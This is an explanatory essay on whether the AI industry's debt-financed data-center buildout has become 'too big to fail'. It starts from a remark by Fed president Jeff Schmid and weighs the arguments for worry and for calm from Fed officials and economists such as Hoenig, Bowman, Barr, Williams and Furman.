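# Is AI too big to fail? Jeff Schmid's question and the answers to it

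## What Schmid asked and what "too big to fail" means

A company or industry is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. The label comes from banking, and most people know it from the 2008 financial crisis. On 4 August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether it was starting to fit the artificial intelligence industry. By then, AI companies and their suppliers were well into the AI buildout, which means building data centers and supplying the chips and power they need, and they were paying for a growing share of it with borrowed money.

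### The remark in Omaha

*Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (Reuters, 6 August 2026) quotes Schmid as saying that, given how the AI industry was financing itself, there were signs that people had to start discussing it "on a macro level", meaning as a matter for the whole economy. He then asked, "is this industry becoming another too big to fail?" Some of his Fed colleagues sounded much calmer in the same article.

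His other, narrower question was whether a circle of contractual commitments, running from a data center to an energy provider and on to a community, was "getting too leveraged". He added, "And if you get a spark that starts a flame, what happens?"

Leverage is the use of borrowed money, usually measured as debt or assets relative to the owners' own money. More leverage means a thinner cushion against losses. If a company buys a $100 million building with $50 million of its own money and $50 million of debt, the building can lose half its value before the lender is exposed. If the company puts in only $10 million and borrows $90 million, a 10% fall wipes out the owners' money, and any further fall exposes the lender. Schmid was asking how thin the cushions had become along a chain of companies that all depend on each other's promises. Neither quotation mentions share prices, the usual subject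 of talk about an AI bubble.

Reuters reported that Schmid spoke on Tuesday but did not name the venue. That same day, the same reporter, Michael Derby, had covered the advance text of Schmid's welcome speech for the Kansas City Fed's Agricultural Economic Summit in Omaha, which the bank has since published. Schmid very probably made the remark at the summit that evening.

Neither question is in the published text, though. Schmid's prepared remarks mention AI only in a passage on inflation, where he blames the buildout for higher prices of chips, computer hardware, building materials and construction. Derby's story, written from that text, doesn't cover AI finance either. Schmid's words in the later Reuters article have the stumbles and repetitions of unscripted speech, so he may well have added them while speaking or in reply to someone in the room.

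The Next Web's *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* came out on 5 August, a day before the Reuters article, and paraphrases the same question. It also reports that Schmid suggested a comparison with earlier investment booms and warned that concentration on this scale can spread one sector's troubles to everyone else. The article supports the gist of the Reuters account, but it quotes none of his words and names no source. Without a recording or transcript, Reuters is the only source for the exact wording.

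### A bank examiner's question

The Federal Reserve System, the central bank of the United States, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks. Schmid is president of the Kansas City bank, which covers seven states in the Plains and Mountain West with more than 650 community banks. He takes part in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, but the regional presidents vote in rotation. He has no vote in 2026 and will next have one in 2028, according to investingLive (2026). In Omaha he stressed that he was giving his own views, so his question was not a statement of Fed policy.

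Schmid came to the question from banking, not economics or technology. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), his first job, in 1981, was as a field examiner for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks. He was later president of American National Bank in Omaha from 1989 to 2007 and ran Mutual of Omaha Bank until 2019, according to investingLive's *Kansas City Fed Pres. Jeffrey Schmid is speaking and says*. He joined the Kansas City Fed in August 2023. An examiner reviewing a loan file asks who has promised to pay whom, and what happens to the others if one of them can't. Schmid is asking much the same thing about the circle, on a larger scale.

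Schmid is not skeptical of AI itself. *Fed's Schmid tells Albuquerque leaders AI could 'bolster' workforce* (Garcia, 2026) reports that he told business leaders in February that the country would need "elements of AI" to make up for a smaller workforce. He was more cautious that day about what AI had already done, suggesting that recent productivity gains might come partly from workers staying longer in their jobs. These views are consistent with his August remark, because a useful technology can still ruin some of the people who lent money to build it.

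Economists at Schmid's bank have been looking at the lending side too. *Beyond Valuations*, a Kansas City Fed research bulletin, attributes the financial risks of AI investment both to the familiar problem of overpriced assets and to long-term structural shifts that the buildout may bring.

Schmid's later public comments on AI have had a different emphasis. On 29 August he sat down with the economist Steven Davis at the Fed's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Hoover Institution's summary of the conversation lists payments, digital assets, competition for banks and crisis management by central banks, but not the financing of AI. Then on 1 October he spoke at a conference on rural investment in Asheville, North Carolina, where, as Brown and Irwin (2026), in *The Fed's long-term interest rate problem*, reported for Axios, he compared the economy to a seven-layer dip. A good one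 has equal amounts of beans and sour cream, he said, but with AI and data centers "there's too much beans in that dip". ("And not enough chips!" said Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed.)

Schmid used the dip comparison to explain how hard it is for the Fed to tell inflation caused by strong demand from inflation caused by short supply, with AI as the overlarge layer of spending. Someone could accept that description without worrying about debt, since an industry that paid cash for everything would also push up the price of concrete. The October remark shows that he still thought the buildout was outsized, but it adds no evidence on whether the buildout is fragile.

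### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase became popular because of Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States. In May 1984, three years after Schmid started at the FDIC, large foreign depositors began pulling their money out of the bank. The FDIC put in capital, and the bank stayed open.

Officials who rescue a bank usually do so because of systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one firm or market stops the wider financial system from working. Banks lend to each other, hold each other's debts and depend on depositors who can withdraw their money in a day. One bank's failure can therefore spread losses or fear to others. If lenders can't tell which banks are hurt, they may pull back from all of them, and even sound businesses then lose their credit.

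A rescue can distort later lending, because lenders who have seen one may expect another. This expectation is called an implicit guarantee. No law or contract obliges the government to repay the lenders, but they lend as if it would, so they accept a lower interest rate. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of failing within the year and repaying nothing. A lender has to charge about 11 percent interest to break even over many loans like this. If the lender thinks the government would cover the loss half the time, the chance of loss drops to one in twenty, and the break-even rate falls to a little over 5 percent. The company can then borrow at less than half the original rate, even though it is just as likely to fail.

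Firms borrow more when debt is cheap, and a lender who expects to be repaid even if the borrower fails has less reason to check how the borrower spends the money. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the loss. The problem can also reinforce itself, because cheap borrowing can help a firm grow, and the larger it grows, the more damage its failure would do and the more plausible a rescue becomes.

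### Hoenig's case against rescues

Thomas Hoenig, who held Schmid's job as president of the Kansas City Fed during the 2008 crisis, was the best-known critic of too-big-to-fail bailouts inside the Fed. Like Schmid, he gave a speech on the subject in Omaha, in March 2009. By then, Washington had put public money into more than 400 financial institutions and committed over $170 billion to the insurer AIG alone. In the speech, *Too Big Has Failed*, Hoenig (2009) argued that officials were avoiding their main task. He said that somebody has to bear the losses in any crisis, and that confidence will not return until the authorities identify those losses and replace the managers responsible.

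Hoenig objected to propping up failed firms under the managers who had wrecked them, but not to public money as such, and he said the Treasury might have to supply some. He was therefore only partly the opponent of bailouts that people often remember. In his plan, public authorities would declare a financial institution insolvent once its capital ran too low or the market refused to fund it. They would take it over, install new managers, remove the bad assets, and keep the essential services running until they could sell the rest to private owners. Shareholders would take the losses. If the firm had proved too large or complex to manage, the authorities would break it up before selling it.

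He gave examples to show that this works even for large banks. At Continental Illinois, the FDIC brought in new top managers and the shareholders lost everything, so in his view the original too-big-to-fail bank did fail. Sweden took over two of its largest banks after a property crash worse than the American one, and got through the crisis at a long-term net cost of under 2 percent of GDP. Japan delayed dealing with its troubled banks, which were left with little capital to finance a recovery. He also thought the hurried mergers of 2008 had made the problem worse, because only the largest banks could afford to buy the failing ones, and doing so made them even larger.

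Defenders of the rescues replied that finance had become more complex and more tightly connected, and that the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 showed what happened when the government let a large firm fail. Others doubted that officials could run a giant bank, or thought a takeover would itself set off a panic. Hoenig agreed that the job would be hard but said leaving failed managers in charge was certain to cost more.

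His plan has a gap that is relevant to AI. He was strict with shareholders and managers but flexible about lenders, and he was prepared to see the authorities guarantee all of a failed firm's liabilities if necessary. That would calm a panic, but it would also lead lenders to expect repayment, which would recreate the implicit guarantee. Wiping out the owners does not remove moral hazard among lenders, who matter a great deal in the AI buildout because it increasingly relies on debt.

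Hoenig continued to argue against too big to fail through 2009. He told Congress that insolvent firms "must be allowed to fail regardless of their size", as HousingWire reported. In *Capitalism and the Process of Renewal*, a June speech at New York University, Hoenig (2009) said that too-big-to-fail institutions were neither inevitable nor desirable. There is no sign that Schmid had Hoenig in mind when he asked about "another" too big to fail, but he holds the post Hoenig held when he made these criticisms.

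### Three claims under one label

People who call AI too big to fail may be making any of three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

They may mean that the sector is so large that a downturn in it would hurt the economy. If companies stopped building data centers, construction crews, chip factories and power companies would lose orders, and shareholders would feel poorer and spend less. This could happen without any bank failing. The warning about concentration that The Next Web attributed to Schmid is mostly about this risk.

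Or they may mean that a failure in AI would spread through finance, so that companies and households with no stake in AI could no longer borrow. An industry's size is a poor guide to whether this would happen. Hoenig began his Omaha speech by recalling the subprime mortgage market, a specialized market that many people had never heard of in 2007. Most policymakers expected its problems to stay there, but they spread because of who held the loans and how much those holders had borrowed. An industry many times larger could shrink without hurting any banks if its owners had paid for everything out of their own profits.

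The remaining claim is a prediction that the government would step in. That decision does not depend only on how much a failure would damage the financial system. In 2008 the authorities rescued AIG but let Lehman Brothers fail, and Lehman's failure did so much harm that people later cited it as the reason for rescuing other firms. A government might also save a company that threatened no bank, because it wanted what the company made.

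Schmid's words best fit the claim about spreading. The spark, the flame and the leveraged circle all describe how trouble passes from one company to the next. "Too big to fail" strictly implies a rescue, but he didn't predict or call for one in either quotation. Evidence that the circle is fragile would answer much of his question. Showing that AI is too big to fail in the full sense also requires evidence about whether Washington would rescue the companies and whether lenders are already counting on it.

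Investors also use the phrase as a compliment. *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail* reports that James Pruskowski, a managing director at Hennion & Walsh Asset Management, compared the AI revolution to the building of the US highway system and called it "too big to fail". He seems to have meant that it will go ahead whatever happens. The comparison is odd, because Congress funded the interstate highways through legislation in the 1950s, while a handful of technology companies have paid for most of the AI buildout. A technology can also survive the companies that built it. Still, a lender who takes "too big to fail" to mean that AI investments cannot lose money may behave much like one who expects a government bailout.

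Hoenig's remedy needed an institution to seize, with a set of accounts and a board to dismiss, and an industry has no single set of accounts or board. Schmid's circle alone includes a data center, a power supplier and a town, each of which owes money or service to different people under different rules. In practice, a rescue of "AI" would have to cover some of these and not others, so a lot depends on exactly what they have promised each other.

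## The case for worry: a circle of contracts built on borrowed money

People who share Schmid's worry usually begin with circular financing, in which a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys from the supplier. The practice is old and legal. Carmakers, for instance, lend people money to buy their cars. In AI, though, the customers are often young companies that spend far more than they earn, and outside lenders have lent large sums based on what those customers have promised to buy.

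The International Monetary Fund counted 14 publicly disclosed deals of this kind in October 2026, according to *Fed governor flags $3.8 trillion in AI obligations while circular financing spreads* (Mark, 2026), a short post on a markets blog. The deals involve $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt. In return, the companies receiving the money have promised $1.4 trillion of future purchases, mostly of cloud services and chips. Even if they spent all $950 billion on those purchases, they would still need another $450 billion from customers, investors or lenders.

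### From the chipmaker to the town

Suppose a chipmaker buys $1 billion of shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $1 billion of sales, gets its cash back less the cost of making the chips, and owns part of the developer. If the developer later fails, the shares become worthless and the chipmaker has in effect given the chips away. Nobody has borrowed anything yet, so the loss would fall only on the chipmaker's shareholders.

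Large cloud companies and chipmakers have put more than $100 billion into AI developers and cloud start-ups this way, Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's Board of Governors, said in a speech on 16 November. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) gives the fullest account of the speech. Barr said the stakes are a fairly small part of the suppliers' balance sheets, but the companies that get the money could not do without it and will eventually need to replace it with revenue from ordinary customers.

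Next, the developer signs a long contract for computing power, often a take-or-pay contract, which requires it to pay for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it all. The developer thus commits to a fixed bill for 2032, for example, before it knows how many people will want AI services then. But the contract is only as reliable as the developer's ability to pay. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a March 2026 draft paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported financing on this scale by themselves. So they rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which have good ratings. The developer agrees to pay the hyperscaler, which rents the building from its owner and still owes that rent if the developer stops paying.

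The builder can now borrow, usually through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns a single project, so that a failure there doesn't drag down the builder's other businesses. The vehicle can offer a lender little besides a building and a lease, so the lender cares a great deal about who signed the lease. Van Nieuwerburgh puts debt at 70 to 80 percent of the value of the buildings and power equipment in these projects. That is normal for real estate but far more than the technology companies carry on their own balance sheets.

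A power company has to build as well. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, around the clock. It needs its own substations and high-voltage lines, which add roughly $400 million to the cost. A utility normally recovers this spending over decades through customers' bills. Utilities that take part in AI financing also borrow from banks. The Fed includes them, along with data-center developers and special purpose vehicles, when it totals the largest banks' exposure to the buildout, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

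The last party is the town, which expects taxes and jobs and may have given something up to get them. States and local governments often exempt data-center equipment from sales tax, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites research finding that these exemptions influence where companies build. The 200-megawatt campus he describes costs about $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for chips and other equipment. With a sales tax of 5 percent, exempting that equipment would cost $280 million in revenue. The town then relies mainly on property tax and wages. It can normally collect unpaid property tax ahead of the mortgage lender, but it gets no tax from a second building if that building is never built.

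The builder or its tenant fills the building with chips, and the money that started the process goes back to the chipmaker. By then a bank or a bond fund, a utility and a town are also involved, relying on a contract without having invested in AI research.

### How weak borrowers use strong companies' credit

A lender putting up money for 20 years wants 20 years of certain rent, but a technology company doesn't want to tie itself to one building for that long when it can't know what chips it will be using in five years. The financing of Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana gets around this with a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum at the end of a lease or loan.

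Van Nieuwerburgh sets out the terms. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and in October 2025 the joint venture borrowed $27 billion, around 90 percent of the project's $30 billion cost. Meta is the only tenant. Its five consecutive four-year leases run from 2029 until the bonds mature in 2049, and it can leave at the end of any lease. But if it leaves and the building sells for less than the guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference. Lenders therefore get their money either from Meta's rent or from the sale plus Meta's guarantee. Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta itself, even though the borrower is a new company with one building and very little equity.

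Meta pays for this flexibility. The bonds yield 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. One percent of $27 billion is $270 million a year, or more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds, which Meta pays through higher rent. In exchange, the debt stays off its accounts. Under current US accounting rules, Meta lists neither the future leases nor the guarantee as a liability, although it is certain to owe money under one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the higher interest because investors value it like a software company, and it would lose more if they started to value it like an infrastructure builder. A page introducing the September version of his paper, Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), refers to debt structures that "mask real risk".

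The leases, contracts and guarantees of seven large technology companies have grown faster than the companies' debt, and the Fed puts the maximum value of these obligations at more than $3 trillion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, Fortune).

Hyperion itself is not very worrying. Meta is highly profitable, and an Advisor Perspectives article (2026) describes the bond as fairly simple, with mutual funds and exchange-traded funds holding most of it. The project isn't circular either, since Meta is renting the building for its own use. The same financing tools would be more worrying if the tenant were a start-up. A start-up cannot give a convincing guarantee, so a stronger company has to give one, and the obvious candidate is a supplier that wants the start-up to keep buying.

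Google owns a stake in Anthropic and sells it computing power. It also backs the leases on a Kentucky data center that Anthropic will use, according to *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026), an essay on a business blog. Brinsa argues that such a guarantee can also secure rights to the computing capacity, so the guarantor may get something for its money. Those rights would be valuable if Anthropic failed because of its own mistakes while other companies still wanted data centers, but worth much less if it failed because demand for AI had dropped everywhere.

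### Nvidia and the neoclouds

The largest documented case involves Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) describes a tally of Nvidia's disclosed support for neoclouds, which the news site The Information compiled in October 2026. As of its July quarter, Nvidia had taken on as much as $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers. These include agreements to pay landlords if tenants default on their leases and promises to buy computing capacity. Nvidia has also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud providers.

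Lenders rarely finance the whole cost of a project, and Nvidia's equity investment helps a neocloud pay for the part they don't cover. The guarantees make lenders more willing to finance the rest. With both, the neocloud can build a data center and fill it with Nvidia chips, and Nvidia records the sale.

Nvidia's guarantees and commitments are more than 20 times the size of its direct investments, so most of its involvement is outside its shareholdings. But $164.5 billion is the most Nvidia could owe, and it would owe all of it only if practically every tenant failed at once and nobody else wanted the space. Its promises to buy capacity would at least leave it with computers to use or rent out.

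*The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) looks at one neocloud, CoreWeave. The figures date from 2025 and the company has changed a lot since, but they give an idea of how a neocloud works. CoreWeave had about $14 billion of debt, nearly a third of it due within a year, and $34 billion of lease payments scheduled through 2028. As much as 70 percent of its revenue came from one customer, Microsoft. Nvidia was both its chip supplier and a major investor. CoreWeave borrowed to expand, using the chips it already owned as collateral.

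No one knows what a used chip will sell for in a few years, which is a problem for lenders who accept chips as collateral. Chipmakers often solve it by guaranteeing the resale value themselves, as Fan Zhijing (2026) explains in *美联储重磅报告* ("Major Fed report"), a Chinese-language summary of the Fed's Financial Stability Report of 13 November. The Fed concluded that the guarantors could be much more exposed to a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets show.

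A guarantee of this sort carries what finance specialists call wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor is likely to be weakest just when it has to pay. If a house burns down, the insurer's other business carries on as usual. But used AI chips lose value quickly when demand falls or when much better chips come out, and the danger of the guarantees depends partly on which of these happens. If demand falls, the chipmaker's sales fall in the same months that its guarantees come due. If better chips come out and the same company makes them, its new sales may cover the cost.

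### What happens when the rent falls

To see how a loss would move around the circle, suppose a data center costs $10 billion. The owner puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion. The tenant, an AI developer, pays $1.5 billion a year in rent and covers all the running costs, so the owner can use all the rent for debt payments. Interest and repayments come to $1.2 billion a year, which would pay off the loan in about ten years at 8 percent interest.

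Lenders judge such a loan by its coverage, the yearly income divided by the yearly debt payments. Here it is $1.5 billion divided by $1.2 billion, or 1.25, which satisfies the lenders. The owner is also satisfied, because it keeps the remaining $300 million, a 15 percent yearly return on its $2 billion.

Two years later the developer's sales are well below its forecasts, and it tells the owner that it can't afford the rent. The contract is take-or-pay, so the owner could refuse to negotiate. But a bankrupt tenant may pay nothing at all, and other data centers are looking for tenants too. The owner agrees to a 30 percent cut. (For simplicity, the table ignores the part of the loan that the owner has already repaid.)

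| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | $1.5 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Yearly debt payments | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Left for the owner | $300 million | –$150 million |
| Coverage | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| Value of the data center, if it falls as much as the rent | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| Value minus debt | $2 billion | –$1 billion |

The owner is now $150 million short every year. A coverage of 1.25 only protects the lender against a fall in rent of up to 20 percent. The owner has little reason to make up the difference itself, because the data center is worth less than the loan and any new money would mostly benefit the lender. And because the borrower is a special purpose vehicle, the owner can usually walk away and lose no more than its original $2 billion.

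The lender can then either accept smaller payments for longer or seize the data center and sell it. At $1.05 billion a year and 8 percent interest, the loan would take a little over 12 years to pay off instead of ten. By those extra years, the original chips will be long out of date and someone will have had to pay for new ones. If the lender instead seizes the data center and sells it in a weak market, it might get $6 billion, which would leave it with a $2 billion loss.

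If a chipmaker has guaranteed the rent, it has to pay the missing $450 million a year. If it has instead promised that the data center will be worth at least $8 billion, it pays $2 billion after the sale. Either way, the lender loses nothing and the chipmaker takes the loss, though it may never have listed the guarantee as a debt. The chipmaker might also dispute what it owes. *Quinn Emanuel maps how AI data centre debt could unravel* (Stan, 2026) reports on a law firm's memo that names deals involving Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Oracle as possible sources of legal disputes if AI chips lose value fast. If a lender takes three years to win such a case, it may have to pay its own debts in the meantime without that money.

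The power company may not lose anything at first. A rent cut doesn't reduce the electricity the computers use, and the utility benefits if cheaper rent keeps the tenant in business. But if the data center closes or runs half empty, the utility has perhaps $400 million of substations and lines with no one to pay for them. Its contract may include a minimum charge, but that isn't worth much when a bankrupt vehicle owes it, unless a stronger company has guaranteed it as well. Otherwise the utility's shareholders bear the cost, or its other customers do if the regulator allows it to raise their bills. The town's tax income falls with the assessed value of the building, which in this example drops by 30 percent.

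Banks routinely survive bad loans like this one, so the trouble would spread only if several data centers failed for the same reason. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that many data centers have a single tenant, and that the hyperscalers themselves depend on a small number of AI developers. A drop in demand for AI would therefore affect many buildings at once. Hyperscalers also own many of their data centers, and when they need less computing power, they may move work from rented buildings into their own. A 10 percent fall in demand for computing could then mean a much larger fall in demand for the landlords' buildings, and the landlords have the most debt.

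Loans secured by chips could make the fall steeper, according to an article in Chicago Policy Review. When chip prices drop, the collateral no longer covers the loan and the lender asks for early repayment. The borrower sells chips to raise the money, which pushes prices down further and leads other lenders to ask for early repayment too. According to the article, the largest technology companies will probably avoid immediate distress, and the danger is to the companies around them, such as infrastructure providers, suppliers and private lenders.

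### What worries the central bankers

By November, Fed officials with more senior roles than Schmid in bank supervision and financial stability were also discussing the circle. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech on 10 November that AI companies' revenue did not yet cover the combined cost of running their existing models and data centers and developing new ones. If returns kept lagging behind costs, she said, share prices could drop sharply and borrowing could become more expensive. Companies might then build less, and households might spend less because their wealth had fallen. She called this a risk and did not predict it.

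Bowman also discussed counterparty risk, the risk that the other party to a contract can't do what it promised. She said the investments by hyperscalers and chip designers in their own customers gave the system "the appearance of circular financing", in EconoTimes' paraphrase. She also said that smaller, riskier companies can use the off-balance-sheet obligations of larger ones as collateral. This makes counterparty risk hard to judge. The lender in the invented example has to assess the developer, the owner and the guarantor. A company that can easily pay one claim may struggle to pay 30, so the lender should also find out how many other data centers the guarantor has backed, though there may be no public list.

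Six days later, in a speech in Milan, Barr discussed what could happen once a fall had started. In *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barr (2026) said that as the financing becomes more complex, investors may find it harder to work out who bears the losses. He also pointed to hedge funds, investment funds that often trade with a lot of borrowed money. If AI investments fell sharply, these funds might have to sell quickly, which would push prices down and force more selling.

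When a fund has borrowed heavily, a small fall in share prices can force it to sell a large part of its holdings. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its own money and $4 billion of borrowed money in AI shares, and its lenders won't let it hold more than five times its own money. If the shares fall by 5 percent, the holdings are worth $4.75 billion. The fund still owes $4 billion, so its own money has shrunk to $750 million. Its limit is now $3.75 billion, so it has to sell $1 billion of shares, about a fifth of its holdings.

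Bargain hunters would normally buy those shares once prices fell too far. But they have to be able to tell an underpriced company from one that is about to owe billions on a guarantee. If secrecy prevents that, they are likely to avoid both, and prices keep falling. In this account, secrecy makes investors afraid of companies that have no losses, though it creates no losses itself.

Barr said he was less concerned about direct losses from unpaid loans than about a sell-off, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that he spent much of the speech on dangers unrelated to loans, such as trading programs that all behave alike. It also reports that 87 percent of the market contacts the Fed surveyed for its November report named AI as a risk to the financial system.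 Their reasons included cyberattacks and a fall in AI earnings as well as complex financing, so they may not all be worried about Schmid's circle.

The financing is hard to trace. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* compares it with private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds. Many of these funds publish lists of their loans, so outsiders can see a good part of what they have lent to software companies. Lending for chips, data centers and power is much harder to observe, partly because it takes so many forms, as the Advisor Perspectives article explains. Hyperscalers borrow privately from insurance companies, some of which increasingly depend on short-term funding themselves. Private-credit funds have lent an estimated $200 billion, some of which they probably borrowed from banks. Other lenders have packaged tens of billions of dollars of loans into securities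 and sold them. A lender that plans to sell a loan next month has less reason to check it carefully, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence that some lenders now make data-center mortgages in order to sell them.

The Bank of England took up the subject more than a year before these speeches by Bowman and Barr. *All chips in!*, a blog post it published in October 2025, forecast that AI infrastructure would need trillions of dollars over five years, with debt paying for a significant share. It warned that the effects of a fall in AI asset prices on financial stability were likely to grow.

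Some commentators think the credit markets are a bigger danger than the stock market. Brian Judge, in a commentary on interest.co.nz, argues that an AI bust would look more like 2007 than the 1930s, when depositors queued outside banks. Much of today's lending comes from bond markets, securitization vehicles and investment funds. When people began to doubt the quality of mortgage loans in 2007, investors stopped renewing their short-term funding to such lenders, which then had to sell assets in a falling market. Judge thinks doubts about data-center debt could have the same effect. That could happen only if the holders of the debt relied on short-term money. Some insurers that lend to hyperscalers do, but a mutual fund that owns Hyperion bonds has far less borrowed money to repay.

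The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank and research center for central banks, warned that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis did, according to The Next Web. The article blamed the buildout's reliance on debt and circular deals. But it neither quotes the warning nor names the report it came from, so it is hard to tell what the BIS was assuming or how likely it thought such a bust was.

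Economists at the BIS had sounded much calmer in January. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged the risks to the economy and financial stability to be "moderate" in *Financing the AI boom*, a staff bulletin that does not necessarily reflect the BIS's position. But they expected AI companies to rely more on debt, with private credit playing a fast-growing role, and they noted that share prices had risen far beyond what the pricing of debt seemed to justify. Some gap is natural, because shareholders collect most of the gains if AI succeeds, while lenders get only their interest. Even so, the economists thought the boom would last only if AI companies met very high earnings expectations.

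*Beyond Valuations*, an October 2026 staff bulletin from Schmid's own bank, the Kansas City Fed, looks past overpriced assets to long-term shifts. It notes that the investment already involves a wide range of industries, financial institutions and markets, and that people fear a "disorderly repricing", in which prices drop suddenly rather than gradually. The commitments can also last for decades. The Hyperion bonds, for example, mature in 2049, and share prices could crash and recover several times before Meta's lenders are repaid.

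The bulletin bears closely on Schmid's question, but it isn't his answer. Staff papers at the regional Fed banks give their authors' views, not the bank president's, and this one came out two months after Schmid spoke in Omaha.

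## The case for calm: profitable borrowers and wary lenders

John Williams, president of the New York Fed, took a much calmer view than Schmid. "I don't see this as a bubble kind of situation," he told Reuters on 31 July, four days before Schmid spoke in Omaha. He said investors are trying to work out how large the benefits of AI will be, a problem he called almost intractable, and markets will be volatile while they try. He acknowledged that companies were borrowing more to build, but said the borrowers had high earnings and that "right now" he was not as worried about what their debt could do to financial stability.

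High earnings give a lender a second source of repayment. Suppose a cloud company earns $100 billion a year from advertising and software, and borrows $100 billion at 5 percent to build data centers. If the data centers prove worthless, the shareholders lose $100 billion, but the company can still pay the $5 billion in yearly interest from its advertising and software earnings. A neocloud that borrowed the same amount for the same purpose would have no other earnings to pay with.

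So Williams's argument works well for Alphabet or Microsoft and badly for CoreWeave. Even for the largest companies it needs a qualification, because their leases, contracts and guarantees also have to come out of earnings and have grown faster than their debt, as Lichtenberg reported. *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat* (Duprey, 2026) reports that by late November the New York Fed's president was pointing to a different problem. The spending that powers American growth is also pushing the Fed toward moves that could hurt the AI industry, most obviously raising interest rates, which would make every new AI loan more expensive.

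Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, took a position between those of Williams and Schmid. On 5 August, the day after Schmid's remark, she said that anyone who looked only at the amount of AI investment and its growth rate could easily call it "very worrisome". She was reassured because many of the commitments were still only announcements. A bust does lasting damage when it leaves behind stranded assets, such as buildings and power lines that will never earn back what they cost. A company that has announced ten data centers and built two can cancel the other eight before they become stranded assets.

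How reassuring this is depends on what the company has signed. If it has only announced a project, it can cancel for free, but a take-or-pay contract may bind it to a building that doesn't exist yet, and the local utility may already have ordered equipment. The point also becomes less reassuring each month as more gets built. Daly herself thought the increase in borrowing might be a problem. She wanted the Fed to build a "dashboard" that would track "what could go wrong that would tip this over", not just what went wrong in 2008.

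Some economists outside the Fed's leadership have also been fairly calm about the financing while expecting trouble elsewhere. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, said in a briefing on AI that he saw little evidence of financial fragility so far, but thought AI spending itself was fragile and could drop sharply. In slides for a New York Fed symposium in April, Hanson (2026) judged that truly systemic risk from private credit seemed remote, but that the risk of "garden variety" stress in credit markets was rising. Both distinguish a bust, in which investors lose money, from a crisis, in which the financial system stops working.

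### Furman's argument

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, makes the fullest case for calm in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026), published on 28 November. It is the fourth post in a planned series of five. The first, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), used the Fed's main economic model to estimate that an AI bust would slow growth without causing anything like a recession. Furman is more nervous about the financial system, because a model can't simulate a weakness that nobody has found yet. He writes that if the AI boom is hiding a big problem, he would expect to find it there.

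Furman's argument does not depend on AI paying off. In a conversation recorded on 12 November, which Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*, Furman said his view on whether AI was a bubble changed from day to day. He thought it might be one because customers can easily switch between AI models and an older model is good enough for most purposes, so it is hard to see how any company will keep its profits. But he had also called Tesla's shares a bubble in April 2017, and they had since risen by about 2,000 percent. He also thought that even a small chance of one AI company taking over everything could justify a very high share price. In the November post he accepts that investors may lose a lot of money, and claims only that those losses are unlikely to spread and grow as losses did in 2008.

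Furman starts from the idea that financial crises come from assets that people wrongly believe are safe. In 2006 many people already thought house prices were too high, but hardly anyone worried about the bonds that banks had built out of mortgages, because credit rating agencies had given them AAA, the highest grade. Financial firms used these bonds as collateral for overnight loans. Lenders relied on the rating and saw no need to study the underlying mortgages, so when the mortgages went bad, they couldn't tell which collateral was still good. Furman argues that without those bonds, the fall in house prices would have caused a nasty drop in homebuilding but no financial crisis. He thinks the AI buildout resembles the homebuilding more than the bonds.

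AI lenders, by contrast, know they are taking a risk and charge for it. CoreWeave's bonds yield about 15 percent, and insurance against a default by Oracle costs roughly four times what it did a year ago. Even the joint venture behind Meta's Hyperion data center had to pay 2¼ percentage points more interest than the US Treasury. At the highest of these rates, a loan starts to look like an investment in shares, because the lender expects some borrowers to fail and relies on the high interest from the others to make up for it.

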